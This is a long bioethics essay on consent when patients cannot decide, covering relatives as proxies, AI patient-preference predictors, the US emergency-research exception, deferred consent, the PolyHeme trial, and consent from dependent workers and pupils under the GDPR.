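Most people accept relatives deciding about emergency research. Mahon and colleagues reviewed 145 studies from 26 countries and found that patients enrolled by a relative were generally positive about it, as were the relatives. *Learning from stakeholders to inform good practice guidance on consent to research* surveyed patients, relatives and staff in 14 English intensive care units. Most agreed with relatives acting as proxies, but a quarter objected to doctors doing so.

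Proxy consent may be less reliable in an emergency. Mahon and colleagues cite a 2012 study of people asked to enrol a critically ill relative in research. Of those who declined, 67% said they were too worried to consider a study at that time, and 29% would have agreed if asked later. A refusal made out of worry is not evidence of what the patient would have wanted. Agreement may be equally unreliable if a frightened husband signs whatever the doctor puts in front of him. Some clinicians in the review doubted whether such distressed relatives had the capacity to give informed consent at all.

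Proxy consent also has practical problems. Relatives disagree with one another, staff may not know which of them should decide, and some patients have nobody to ask. Most women who had bled severely after childbirth thought researchers should not ask their partners for consent at such a moment, and many partners said the burden would be too great. Relatives were less distressed when staff told them how the patient was doing before asking for consent.

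Suppose a hospital wants to test its scan-reading tool on the woman from the car crash, and her husband arrives while she is in surgery. He can tell the doctors about her allergies and her religion, but he is too upset to weigh up a trial. The study in which surrogates identified nine of 43 willing trial participants suggests that he would be a poor guide to her wishes about research even if he were calm. Asking after enrolment avoids this conversation, but the trial then starts without anyone's permission.

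### AI as the proxy

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea of a statistical rule into a proposal for a patient preference predictor, a computer model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains the method. Researchers survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record their age, religion, education and other characteristics. The model then uses the correlations between these characteristics and people's answers to predict what a particular patient would want. If 90% of people like her would refuse antibiotics in advanced dementia, she probably would too.

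In their 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version. They would further train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on the patient's emails, health records, questionnaire answers and perhaps social media posts. The model would predict what treatment she wanted, how much she wanted her family involved, and how certain she was. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue even though most women of her age would not.

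Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had doubted that the personalised version could work, later helped build an early prototype with a different kind of machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants. The models predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation. All three, including a simple model that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

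Tests of language models have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic cancer patients from real patients' answers and gave GPT-4 examples of their choices. The model correctly predicted 70.5% of further choices between two treatments when it had 28 examples per patient, but only 53%, about as good as a coin toss, when it had five. In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), GPT-4 predicted which kidney offers 605 synthetic patients would accept, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% with one earlier choice to 80.0% with five. Synthetic patients are probably more consistent than real ones, which would make them easier to predict, but newer models may do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

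*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving language models 20 examples of a person's kidney allocation decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information for better predictions, but the language models did not use it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by adding a sentence about the patient's values to a medical case. The models' recommendations shifted only modestly. Their default leanings also differed, so a patient's treatment could depend on which model the hospital uses.

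In 2026 Earp and colleagues cite a project that simulated 1,052 people after two-hour interviews and scored "about 85%". That score is relative to how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulation matches about 68% of them, the same figure as for human surrogates in the 2006 review. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its participants, but those participants could answer for themselves. For patients who cannot, researchers have no correct answers to compare with the predictions, a problem that also affects every test of human surrogates.

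### Averages, reasons and pressure

One objection to even a very accurate predictor is that it replaces the person with an average. Critics of Rid and Wendler's version think that treating a woman according to her age and religion fails to respect her, even if the prediction is correct. Using personal data partly answers this objection, but Starke and Jox warn that a language model may fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem developers can fix by changing how they train the model. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that such training works for a patient with unusual views.

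Personal data can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of doctors. A model trained on those records could treat that mistrust as a wish for resuscitation.

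A second objection is that a machine cannot appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we do not demand this of people. If a woman told her brother last month that she would never want dialysis, doctors would accept his report even if he did not know why. A predictor could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The family could then check the email and judge whether it still applied. This answers the objection well, but a prediction is still not the patient's decision. A better use, which Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style, is to let the model draft an advance directive that the person corrects and approves while still competent. The hospital would then be following the patient's expressed wishes. For patients who never had the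 chance to approve one, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictions to improve decisions about the patient's best interests.

Families may also feel that they have to follow the prediction. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a predictor works well, relatives and clinicians might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it rather than choose what they think is best for the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that using it should be optional and that families already have to justify their choices when doctors disagree. They add that a conflicting prediction might reveal that relatives are thinking of money or their own emotional needs. In the *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviews, 21 of the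 26 surrogates supported the idea of predictors. But surrogates wanted to control how doctors used them, and some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. That fear is reasonable if the organisation that pays for the care also chooses the software.

### False proxies

Predicting a person's choices accurately does not give anyone the authority to make them. A stranger who predicts a man's choices correctly 90% of the time is still not his proxy, though his wife may be, even if she is right only 68% of the time. Accurate software has no such authority either, although a competent person could appoint it. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that advance directives could let people choose between a surrogate and a predictor. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, applies a similar principle to AI assistants, arguing that the authority to act for someone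 comes from a mandate that person can revoke, not from owning or running the system.

One person can be a proxy for another only if the other person cannot decide or cannot be asked. The proxy also needs authority from that person or from the law, and must use it to serve that person's values or interests. Someone with a strong stake in the decision should not make it, even if they have formal authority. By these tests, several parties who routinely agree to AI systems on other people's behalf are not proxies.

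An employer that signs a contract for warehouse monitoring software can agree to share its own data and pay the bill, but it cannot consent for the packer whom the software scores. The packer is competent and works in the building, so his manager could ask him. He never appointed his employer to decide for him, and the employer profits from the monitoring. Pressure from the employer may make his own consent invalid, but it does not give the employer the right to consent for him.

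The owner of a smart speaker may decide what devices to keep in her home, but she cannot consent on behalf of her dinner guests to having their voices recorded. She can warn them and switch the speaker off if anyone objects. She can usually decide for her own small child, because parents have that authority in law, but not for the child's friend from next door, whose parents she can phone.

People who use chatbots often give them information about others. Suppose a woman has legal authority to make medical decisions for her mother, who has dementia. She asks a chatbot about her mother's tablets and pastes in the medical records, along with messages from her brother about his drinking. She can permit the use of the records for her mother's care, but not for the company's other purposes. She may not need her brother's permission to ask for advice about him, just as she could talk to a friend,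 but she cannot agree on his behalf to let the company keep his messages or train a model on them. Having her tick a box to confirm that everyone mentioned has consented may shift the blame to her, but it does not give the company her brother's consent.

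## Deferred consent in emergencies

Deferred consent means enrolling a patient first and asking whether to continue later, once the patient or a representative can answer. Researchers may use it when the patient cannot answer, no relative can be reached, and doctors have minutes to act. Under a waiver of consent, they need not ask anyone at any point. The two overlap in practice because many patients never become able to answer. Mahon and colleagues cite a study of 498 critically ill patients in which only 2.6% could consent before enrolment and about a third recovered enough to do so afterwards.

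### Treatment and research

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without anyone's consent, unless they have reason to think she would refuse, as Dr. Shulman had in Georgette Malette's case. Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, traces this exception in American law to the doctor's duty to help when a life is in danger and to the assumption that the patient would have agreed in order to survive. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* points out that time pressure does not excuse a doctor from asking a patient who can still decide.

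Neither justification covers research. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious woman chooses the operation for her benefit. In a trial, researchers may assign her treatment at random and add scans and blood tests that help only future patients. A duty to rescue her doesn't require any of this. Her wish to live is also poor evidence that she would join a trial. In the imagined-stroke study described earlier, nearly all the patients wanted the clot-dissolving drug, but fewer than a quarter would have entered a standard trial.

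### The American exception

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created an exception to informed consent for emergency research. *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24) lists what an institutional review board (a US research ethics committee) must find before it approves such a study. A doctor who has no other part in the study must agree with the findings.

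The patients' lives must be in danger, the available treatments must be "unproven or unsatisfactory", and a study must be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. The study may be randomised and may use a placebo. A trial of splints for broken wrists would not qualify, even if the patients urgently wanted help, because their lives would not be in danger.

Consent must also be infeasible, which requires all three of the following to be true. The patients' condition prevents them from consenting, the treatment has to start before their representatives could decide, and researchers have no reasonable way of knowing in advance who will need it. A study of patients who bleed during planned heart surgery would probably not meet the third requirement, because researchers could ask everyone scheduled for surgery for consent the week before.

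Taking part in the research must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit. They must need some intervention anyway, animal studies and other earlier evidence must suggest that the new one could help them, and its risks must be reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment. This requirement brings the research closer to treatment, since a patient who wants to live has some reason to accept a promising therapy. It also rules out studies that help only future patients, even if those studies are very safe.

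The board must find that the study "could not practicably be carried out" without the exception. If enough patients arrive awake, or with relatives who can decide, the researchers should enrol those patients instead.

Even with the board's approval, researchers must still try to get consent. They must work out from evidence how long the treatment can wait, and try to reach a legal representative within that time. If they find none, they must try to reach another family member, who has no authority to consent but may object. They must report these efforts to the board. They must also consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and later their results, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data.

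Afterwards, the researchers must tell the patient about the study as soon as feasible, or a representative or relative if the patient is still incapacitated. They must also explain that the patient can leave the study at any time without penalty. If the patient dies before the researchers reach anyone, they give the family this information if they can.

The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to ask a legally authorised representative for consent when a patient cannot give it. If no representative is available and the research cannot wait, they may start without consent, provided that the condition that prevents consent is a necessary characteristic of the group they are studying, the protocol explains why they need such patients, and an ethics committee has approved the study.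 The patients' lives need not be in danger, and the research need not benefit them if its risks and burdens are minimal.

The Declaration is stricter than the American rule about what happens after enrollment. Researchers must obtain consent for the patient to remain in the study as soon as possible, either from a representative or from the patient once she can give it. The American rule requires them only to inform her and let her leave, so a patient who is told about the trial and says nothing can stay in it.

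Both texts fit the deeply unconscious patient better than the frightened, half-alert one. *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research* (Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit, 2025) reports on a workshop about such cases. It notes that capacity in an emergency is a matter of degree, and that FDA guidance suggests at least offering patients a chance to object, though little is known about how to do this well. In a Dutch sepsis trial, *FLUid management and InDividualized resuscitation in Sepsis (FLUIDS)*, researchers tell the patient or a representative about the study whenever possible, include the patient unless one of them says no, and seek written consent later. This way, a patient too ill to authorise a study can still refuse to take part.

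### The cost of asking first

Asking for consent takes time, and some treatments work less well with every minute of delay. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011) describes a letter to *The Lancet* by Ian Roberts and four colleagues. They found that treatment in a large trial on severe head injury started more than an hour later where relatives had to give written consent. They also argued that "consent rituals" cost about a sixth of the injured patients in CRASH-2, a trial of the bleeding-reducing drug tranexamic acid, the chance to benefit. They concluded that if asking for consent could reduce or obscure a treatment's effect, asking is unethical, even when the patient is conscious and the relatives are in the building.

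Roberts and his colleagues inferred this harm from two trials rather than observing it directly. In a later reply to critics, they explained that they had measured the delay caused by consent, an average of 1.2 hours, in the head-injury trial CRASH-1. The evidence that delay matters came from CRASH-2, where tranexamic acid was less effective the later patients received it after injury. They assumed that consent had caused a similar delay in CRASH-2, which is reasonable but makes the figure of one in six an estimate.

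CRASH-1 tested steroids and showed that they increased deaths. In that trial, where Roberts and his colleagues measured the delay, waiting an hour for a signature therefore didn't harm patients and may have protected some of them. Epstein and Wilson (2011) published one of several replies to Roberts and his colleagues. In another, Zutlevics, who chaired a hospital ethics committee in Australia, objected that their argument relied on hindsight and looked valid only because the drug had worked. Roberts and his colleagues answered that a delay can hide harmful effects as easily as good ones. This is a good argument about the quality of the evidence, because a trial that starts a drug two hours after injury doesn't test the effect of giving it within an hour, as doctors would in practice. But it doesn't show that asking for consent harms the people in the trial, since nobody knows beforehand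 whether they would be better off with the drug.

Roberts and his colleagues also complained of a double standard. Doctors had given steroids for head injuries outside trials for more than 30 years. A doctor could give them to an unconscious patient as ordinary emergency treatment, but had to look for a relative first if the patient was to join a trial testing whether steroids increased the risk of death. This is a strong objection to heavy consent rules for trials that compare treatments already in use, because the patient might have received either one anyway. It is much weaker when the trial involves a new product or withholds something that works.

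Epstein and Wilson agreed that consent in an emergency is a ritual that fails to respect the patient's autonomy. They still wanted to keep it until the research industry had proved itself trustworthy, because they feared that companies would exploit its removal. Roberts and his colleagues replied that protecting patients from bad trials is the job of ethics committees, not of seriously ill people and their distressed relatives. Committees are better placed to judge a trial, but this argument depends on their doing it well.

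The stroke trial protocol *Multicenter randomized clinical trial of endovascular treatment for acute ischemic stroke* gives a second example of how delaying treatment to ask for consent can harm patients. An earlier trial had shown that proper consent took more than an hour, even with a representative present. When doctors remove the clot through an artery, each hour of delay leaves six or seven more patients in every 100 disabled. Researchers also judged in retrospect that 80–96% of eligible patients had lacked the capacity to decide when they arrived, so for most of them the extra hour would have produced a signature but not valid consent.

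### What a later yes can do

If researchers enrol a patient before she can consent and she agrees later, her agreement may seem to make the enrolment permissible. In 1972, Gerald Dworkin suggested something similar about parents, comparing their interference to a wager that the child will later see its wisdom. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) developed the idea into a theory of when we may coerce people for their own good. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes Carter's condition that the person must have consented beforehand, consent explicitly afterwards, or be disposed to consent when asked or when given some relevant piece of information. On this view, a man held back from an unsafe bridge makes the interference legitimate by accepting it once he hears about the rotten planks.

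One difficulty is that people may approve afterwards simply because things turned out well. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks you out, you miss your flight, and the plane explodes. You are glad they did it, but you can still have them prosecuted. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, accepts the example and argues that critics have confused consent with gratitude. On his account, consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. People can be grateful and still mind. If a prankster throws your bag into a river and you learn that a scorpion had crawled inside, you may be relieved and still want him to pay for the bag.

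Separating consent from gratitude does not remove the influence of luck, because whether patients mind having been enrolled also depends on how things went. Suppose a doctor enrols two unconscious patients on the same evidence. One walks out of the hospital and doesn't mind having been enrolled, while the other wakes up unable to speak and minds very much. If enrolment is permissible only if the patient later consents, the doctor acted rightly towards the first patient and wrongly towards the second, though she did the same thing for both.

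One objection to relying on later consent is that a patient might be struck by lightning before she can give it. Chwang replies that we can judge the doctor by what the doctor could reasonably have expected. He points out that ordinary consent can also go wrong by accident, for instance if someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed. If we excuse the surgeon because of what he reasonably believed, we should also excuse the doctor whose patient dies before consenting. But Chwang admits that on this approach "consent conveys no power at all", and that the authority comes from the justified expectation of consent. That makes later consent a form of individual hypothetical consent, with the advantage that the doctor can sometimes check her guess.

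Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes a view that fits emergency research better. If the man on the bridge condemns the person who held him back, any further interference would be wrong, but the original interference would not become wrong. On this view, what the researchers knew at the time must justify the enrolment, and the patient's answer decides what may happen from then on.

A patient asked for consent after emergency treatment can authorise or refuse further doses, follow-up scans and the use of her records. She may also forgive the researchers or give up a complaint. But her answer cannot take a drug out of her blood or give her the treatment the other group received. The authority of later consent also depends on how staff obtain it. Chwang thinks approval is worthless if someone has bypassed the person's reasoning, as in brainwashing. Hospitals do nothing so drastic, but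 in the studies Mahon and colleagues reviewed, staff described pressure to get consent before the patient went home, and some patients remembered little of the conversation.

### What patients and families say

Most people enrolled this way accept it. In the review by Mahon and colleagues, between 61% and 100% of patients and relatives with experience of deferred consent found it acceptable, except in one stroke trial, where many disagreed. Research staff rarely met anyone who declined to continue. As the philosophers' objection would predict, approval differed between patients whose illness had ended well and those whose illness had ended badly, and people viewed their inclusion more positively when they learned that the trial had produced good results.

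ESCAPE, a trial of removing clots after a stroke, was the exception in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts it with *Patient and proxies’ attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials*, in which 87% of the people interviewed accepted deferral in stroke trials. The researchers who conducted those interviews suggested that poor understanding of randomisation could explain the difference. That may be so, but their own participants, most of whom approved, also had trouble recalling and understanding the study. If confusion is a reason to discount the ESCAPE patients' objections, it is also a reason to discount the interviewees' approval.

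People can also accept deferred consent without preferring it. *Deferred Consent in an Acute Stroke Trial* surveyed 89 patients and relatives after a trial of early treatment for bleeding around the brain. Of these, 82 agreed with deferring consent, but only 31 preferred it. Another 32 had no preference, and 15 would have wanted researchers to ask immediately.

Full waivers have less support. In the review by Mahon and colleagues, some studies of patients and the public found clear opposition, others found acceptance of around 50–60%, and some found general support. In a survey of 23,832 ambulance and other emergency medical staff, only 30.9% agreed that it is ever acceptable to enrol patients without consent. People tend to accept their own enrolment without consent more readily than the practice in general. In one American study, residents of buildings in a cardiac arrest trial strongly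 supported the trial but often strongly opposed waiving consent, even though the trial was doing so. Answers seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

Deferred consent is tested hardest in trials where most patients die. INCEPTION was a Dutch trial for people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not restarted with ordinary resuscitation. It compared continued resuscitation with connecting the patient to a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Researchers sought consent afterwards to use the data, and Dutch law waived consent for patients who had died before anyone could give it. Eussen and colleagues sent questionnaires to survivors and relatives, in most cases more than four years later. Of the 32 who replied, 26 approved of enrolling patients this way and three disapproved. Bereaved relatives did not appear more critical than survivors, though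 the numbers were small. But seven of the 32 said they had not been aware of the trial.

### The silent dead

The approval rate leaves out most of the patients in INCEPTION. The seven hospitals in the survey had enrolled 88 people. Of these, 17 eventually consented for themselves, relatives consented for another 14 who died, and 57 died before anyone consented. The researchers received answers from relatives of only eight of these 57, mainly because they lacked contact details for the others.

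A simpler example shows how much this can matter. Suppose researchers enrol 100 people. Forty die before anyone can ask them, and 54 of the 60 survivors approve. The researchers can truthfully report that 90% of those they asked approved. But only 54% of the people they enrolled ever did. What the other 40 would have said makes a large difference:

| Share of the 40 dead who would have approved | Approval among all 100 |
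|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Half | 74% |
| The same share as survivors (90%) | 90% |
| All | 94% |

To report 90% approval for the whole group, the researchers must assume that the patients who died would have approved at the same rate as the survivors. We have some reason to doubt this, since approval depends on outcomes and those who died had the worst outcome. But a patient who was about to die under standard care might have been especially keen to try something new. A survey of survivors can't settle this. Asking relatives helps a little, but they are often wrong about what patients would choose, and the relatives researchers can find may differ from the rest.

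If a trial left out patients who died before they could consent, it would record hardly any deaths, and a treatment that killed people could look safe. Researchers therefore need to include these patients' data without consent. The value of the data and the small harm to the dead justify this, and the high approval rate among survivors should play no part. Researchers should at least tell families about the trial. Mahon and colleagues found no agreement on when or how to tell them, but most bereaved parents said they would want to know. A review of cardiac arrest trials found no negative responses when researchers told relatives of patients who had died.

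### PolyHeme

In the mid-2000s the company Northfield Laboratories used the American exception to test PolyHeme, an oxygen-carrying blood substitute, on injured people who were losing a dangerous amount of blood. In the ambulance, each patient received either PolyHeme or saline. This part of the trial met the exception's conditions well, because saline replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen, ambulances carried no blood, and many such patients died before they reached a hospital.

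The trial continued inside the hospital. Patients who had started on saline now received blood as needed, while those who had started on PolyHeme kept receiving it instead of blood, for up to 12 hours and a maximum of six units. Staff tried to obtain consent at this point, but if they got no answer, the patient stayed in the trial.

The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson objected in an open letter, which Grassley (2006), then chairman of the US Senate Finance Committee, forwarded to the FDA. They supported trials without consent in general and thought PolyHeme worth testing. But blood was the standard treatment for these patients, and every hospital in the trial had it. In their view, the exception ended once suitable blood was available, and researchers then needed consent to withhold it. They suspected that the 12 hours were meant to imitate conditions for wounded soldiers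 far from a field hospital. The trial's patients reached hospital in a median of 26 minutes, according to *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a review of such products.

Northfield replied that blood is not satisfactory for every patient, and a defender of the trial pointed out that transfusions are associated with organ failure. Kipnis and his colleagues answered that this association doesn't show that transfusions cause harm, because badly injured people need more transfusions just as they need more bandages. The company had better support from a 1998 FDA information sheet. As Stonecipher explains, the sheet counted a treatment as "unproven or unsatisfactory" whenever experts did not know whether the new one was at least as good.

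This reading greatly weakens the condition. Any randomised trial needs uncertainty about which treatment is better in order to be ethical, even when every patient has signed a consent form. If the same uncertainty also shows that the existing treatment is unsatisfactory, every properly designed trial would meet the condition. Stonecipher concludes that the trial may have complied with the FDA's guidance but not with a reasonable reading of the regulation. He is right, and Kipnis and his colleagues proposed a better solution, which was to separate the two stages and, once blood was ready, stop giving PolyHeme to patients who had not consented.

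ITN Online (2007) reported more heart attacks and deaths in the PolyHeme group of Northfield's trial than among the controls. Moore, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*, judged the outcomes comparable overall, though with more adverse events, and thought the benefits outweighed the risks where blood is needed but unavailable. Better results would not have excused the hospital stage, because patients went without an effective treatment that the hospital had available, and nobody had agreed to this on their behalf.

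### An AI tool in the emergency room

Emergency departments can use AI to decide who needs help first, read scans and predict which patients will deteriorate. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that few dealt seriously with urgency or high stakes. It suggests that urgency might justify more flexible rules, while high stakes might call for stricter ones. The American exception combines both approaches. It lets researchers skip consent only when the danger is great, and it requires safeguards that ordinary trials do not need.

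If a hospital has already adopted its scan-reading tool as part of normal care, doctors need no special permission to use it on the unconscious woman from the car crash, because that use is treatment. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* describes a framework by Rose and Shapiro under which patients should give full consent to autonomous or diagnostic systems that considerably change clinical standards, but need only be notified of tools that support a clinician. This patient can't even be notified until she wakes up.

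Matters are different if the hospital wants to find out whether the tool works. The exception explicitly covers devices as well as drugs, but whether a study qualifies depends on what the tool does and what it replaces. Here is how three possible studies of the same tool would fare:

| Condition | Tool advises at night, when nobody qualified can read the scan | Tool replaces a radiologist who is on duty | Tool runs in the background and doctors never see its advice |
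|---|---|---|---|
| Life in danger, existing care unsatisfactory | Probably met | Fails on existing care | Fails on existing care if a radiologist reads the scan |
| No time to ask anyone | Met, unless a relative is there | Met, unless a relative is there | Fails, because the test can wait |
| Prospect of direct benefit | Met if earlier tests are good | Doubtful | Fails |
| Impracticable without the exception | Probably met | Doubtful | Fails, because stored scans would do |

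The night-time study resembles the ambulance stage of the PolyHeme trial. The patient needs a decision at once, and the alternative is a tired junior doctor's guess. Software has no animal studies, so the evidence of likely benefit would have to come from testing the same version of the tool on older scans of similar patients whose injuries are now known. If the radiologist arrives at six in the morning, the exception to consent should end then.

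The study that replaces a radiologist on duty repeats the mistake of the hospital stage. Radiologists do miss injuries, and the company might add that nobody knows whether its tool misses fewer. Those are good reasons to run a trial with patients who can consent. A trial that gave every patient the radiologist's reading and added the tool's advice for half would be easier to defend, since nobody would lose standard care. The company would still have to show that standard care is unsatisfactory.

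Background testing is the safest of the three studies but the furthest from meeting the exception, because it offers the patient no benefit. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues, 2026) shows how such research was handled under different rules in Canada, where two studies gave comatose patients an extra brain scan to see whether it could predict death. The scan had no therapeutic benefit and carried a small risk from the contrast dye. Of 291 eligible patients, 252 were later covered by deferred consent, 34 were covered by a waiver because the researchers could not reach anyone, and five were not included because their families refused. Only 51 of the 252 consents came from the patients themselves. The researchers did not ask relatives beforehand, even those in the hospital, because the scan had to happen immediately. This is hard to reconcile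 with the Declaration of Helsinki unless a relative who is in the hospital can count as unavailable.

A hospital testing software in the background has less excuse for skipping consent, because the software can read a stored scan just as well a month later. The hospital can treat the woman and ask for her consent after she recovers. If she never recovers, a review board may still allow the test. Brown and colleagues mention a recent FDA rule that lets boards waive consent for minimal-risk studies. This waiver is separate from the emergency exception and has its own problems.

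In all three studies, a patient's right to withdraw may mean little by the time she hears of it, because the software has already analyzed her scan and the surgeon may have acted on its advice. She can still refuse follow-up and further use of her data, but this helps only if the hospital has kept that choice open. Once a company has trained a new model on her scan, it can delete the file, but removing the scan's influence on the model is much harder. The emergency doesn't require training a new model right away, so the hospital should keep her scan out of training until she has answered.

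## Consent from people who depend on the one who asks

Once the crash patient has recovered, she can refuse a follow-up scan without losing anything she needs. Workers, pupils and refugees may understand the question perfectly, but they often have to answer someone who controls their wages, grades or food, and they usually say yes.

There is a simple argument that this yes is worthless. Applied to the warehouse packer whose manager asks him to accept an AI monitor, it runs as follows:

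1. If the packer refuses, he will pay a cost, such as losing shifts.
2. The manager who is asking controls that cost.
3. So the packer's agreement shows only that he expected refusing to be worse.
4. Agreement that shows only this is not valid consent.
5. So the packer has not validly consented.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that is sometimes false. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) describe an employer who asks office staff for permission to film them and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere. Staff lose nothing by refusing, so a powerful party can sometimes get valid consent. But the staff also have to believe that refusing is safe. If the packer has seen two colleagues lose shifts after complaining, he may sign out of fear even if his manager would never punish him.

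Premise 2 distinguishes the packer from a patient who will die without an operation. Refusing would harm her far more than it would harm him, but the harm would come from her tumour and not from the surgeon, which is why Wertheimer thinks she can validly consent. Suppose the surgeon will operate only if she also lets the hospital sell her scans to an AI company. She would then die if she refused the sale, because of the surgeon's condition. Her consent to the operation is still valid, but her consent to the sale is not if she was already entitled to the operation.

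Premise 4 is too broad. Anyone who agrees to something expects refusing to be worse, or they would refuse. A woman who pays €3 for bread would rather have the bread than the money, and the baker controls whether she gets it. If that made her consent invalid, hardly any contract would be valid. The narrower view that Eyal credits to Miller and Wertheimer is a better premise, because only the options that the asker unfairly takes away count against consent. The baker has no duty to give bread away, but the manager may well have a duty not to cut someone's shifts for saying no.

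The repaired argument depends on what the packer is entitled to. His employer might say that he has no more right to a job without a monitor than to a job without a uniform. Whether that is true depends on what employers owe their workers, which a theory of consent cannot settle.

### Threats, unfair offers and bad luck

Wertheimer counts a proposal as a threat, rather than an offer, if refusing it would leave the person below a baseline, which is roughly the position they are entitled to be in without the proposal. If a packer has 40 hours a week and his manager says he will get 25 unless he signs, that is a threat. It is coercive if he has no reasonable choice but to give in.

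Exploitation is unfair use of someone's need, and it can happen without a threat. Suppose a translator has been out of work for three months. An agency offers her a job at half the usual rate if she lets it train a voice model on her recordings. If she refuses, she is no worse off than before. Wertheimer thinks people can validly consent to an exploitative deal that leaves them better off. The translator would lose the job if her consent were declared invalid, so a rule that made the agency pay a fair rate would help her more.

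A person can also lack alternatives through bad luck, as the patient with the tumour does. People without alternatives are easier to coerce and exploit. For example, a packer in a town with one warehouse can't respond to a threat by quitting.

Distinguishing offers from threats has an awkward result for monitoring at work. If a warehouse requires only new staff to accept a monitor, it is arguably making them an offer. If it imposes the same monitor on existing staff, on pain of dismissal, it is making a threat. Yet the two groups do the same job and sign the same form. If every warehouse in the region adopts the monitor, applicants have as little choice as existing staff, but a law that covered only threats would not protect them, because nobody has threatened them.

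### What European law presumes

Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. Under Recital 43, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, consent should not be a valid ground when there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, particularly when the organisation is a public authority. The reason is that consent is unlikely to be free in such cases.

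The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, thinks employees are unlikely to be able to respond freely when an employer asks to switch on camera monitoring. It concludes that the legal ground for most processing of employees' data "cannot and should not" be consent. An employer can rely on consent only in exceptional circumstances, by showing that refusal has no adverse consequences at all. The Board's example is a film crew working in an office, where employees who don't want to be filmed are given equivalent desks elsewhere.

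The guidelines also cover requests like the surgeon's, which tie something people want to something they would rather not give. Their example is a photo-editing app that works only if users let it track their location for advertising. Editing a photo requires neither location tracking nor advertising, so the users' consent is not freely given.

An employer that cannot rely on consent may still monitor a packer on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in running the warehouse, without asking him. The packer loses the chance to refuse, but the employer has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, which a signed consent form could never prove. This leaves a packer who could not safely refuse better off, because a regulator can check the employer's reasons much more easily than whether he agreed freely.

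Regulators penalise employers for choosing the wrong legal ground for processing personal data. The law firm Blake Morgan's note *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* describes a fine on the accounting firm PwC for relying on its employees' consent where this was not appropriate.

### Twenty-two pupils

The use of facial recognition at a school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested how far this presumption goes. For three weeks a camera filmed 22 upper secondary pupils as they entered their classroom, and software compared their faces with photographs the school had stored. The school board said that taking attendance used up 10 minutes of every lesson and that facial recognition would save 17,280 hours a year.

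*Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the decision by the data protection authority, Datainspektionen, describes some precautions the board had taken. The pupils' guardians gave explicit approval. Pupils could decline and have teachers record their attendance the old way, and pupils who took part could withdraw at any time. The data stayed on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard.

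Datainspektionen, Sweden's data protection authority, held that the consent to facial recognition was invalid because pupils depend on their school for grades, student aid and their chances of further study or work. Many of them are also children. The authority accepted that consent might be suitable for school photographs, but attendance is different because schools have a legal duty to check it and the record matters a great deal to the pupil. The fine of 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, was the authority's first under the GDPR (Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, 2019). An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the decision (MLex, *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school*, 2021).

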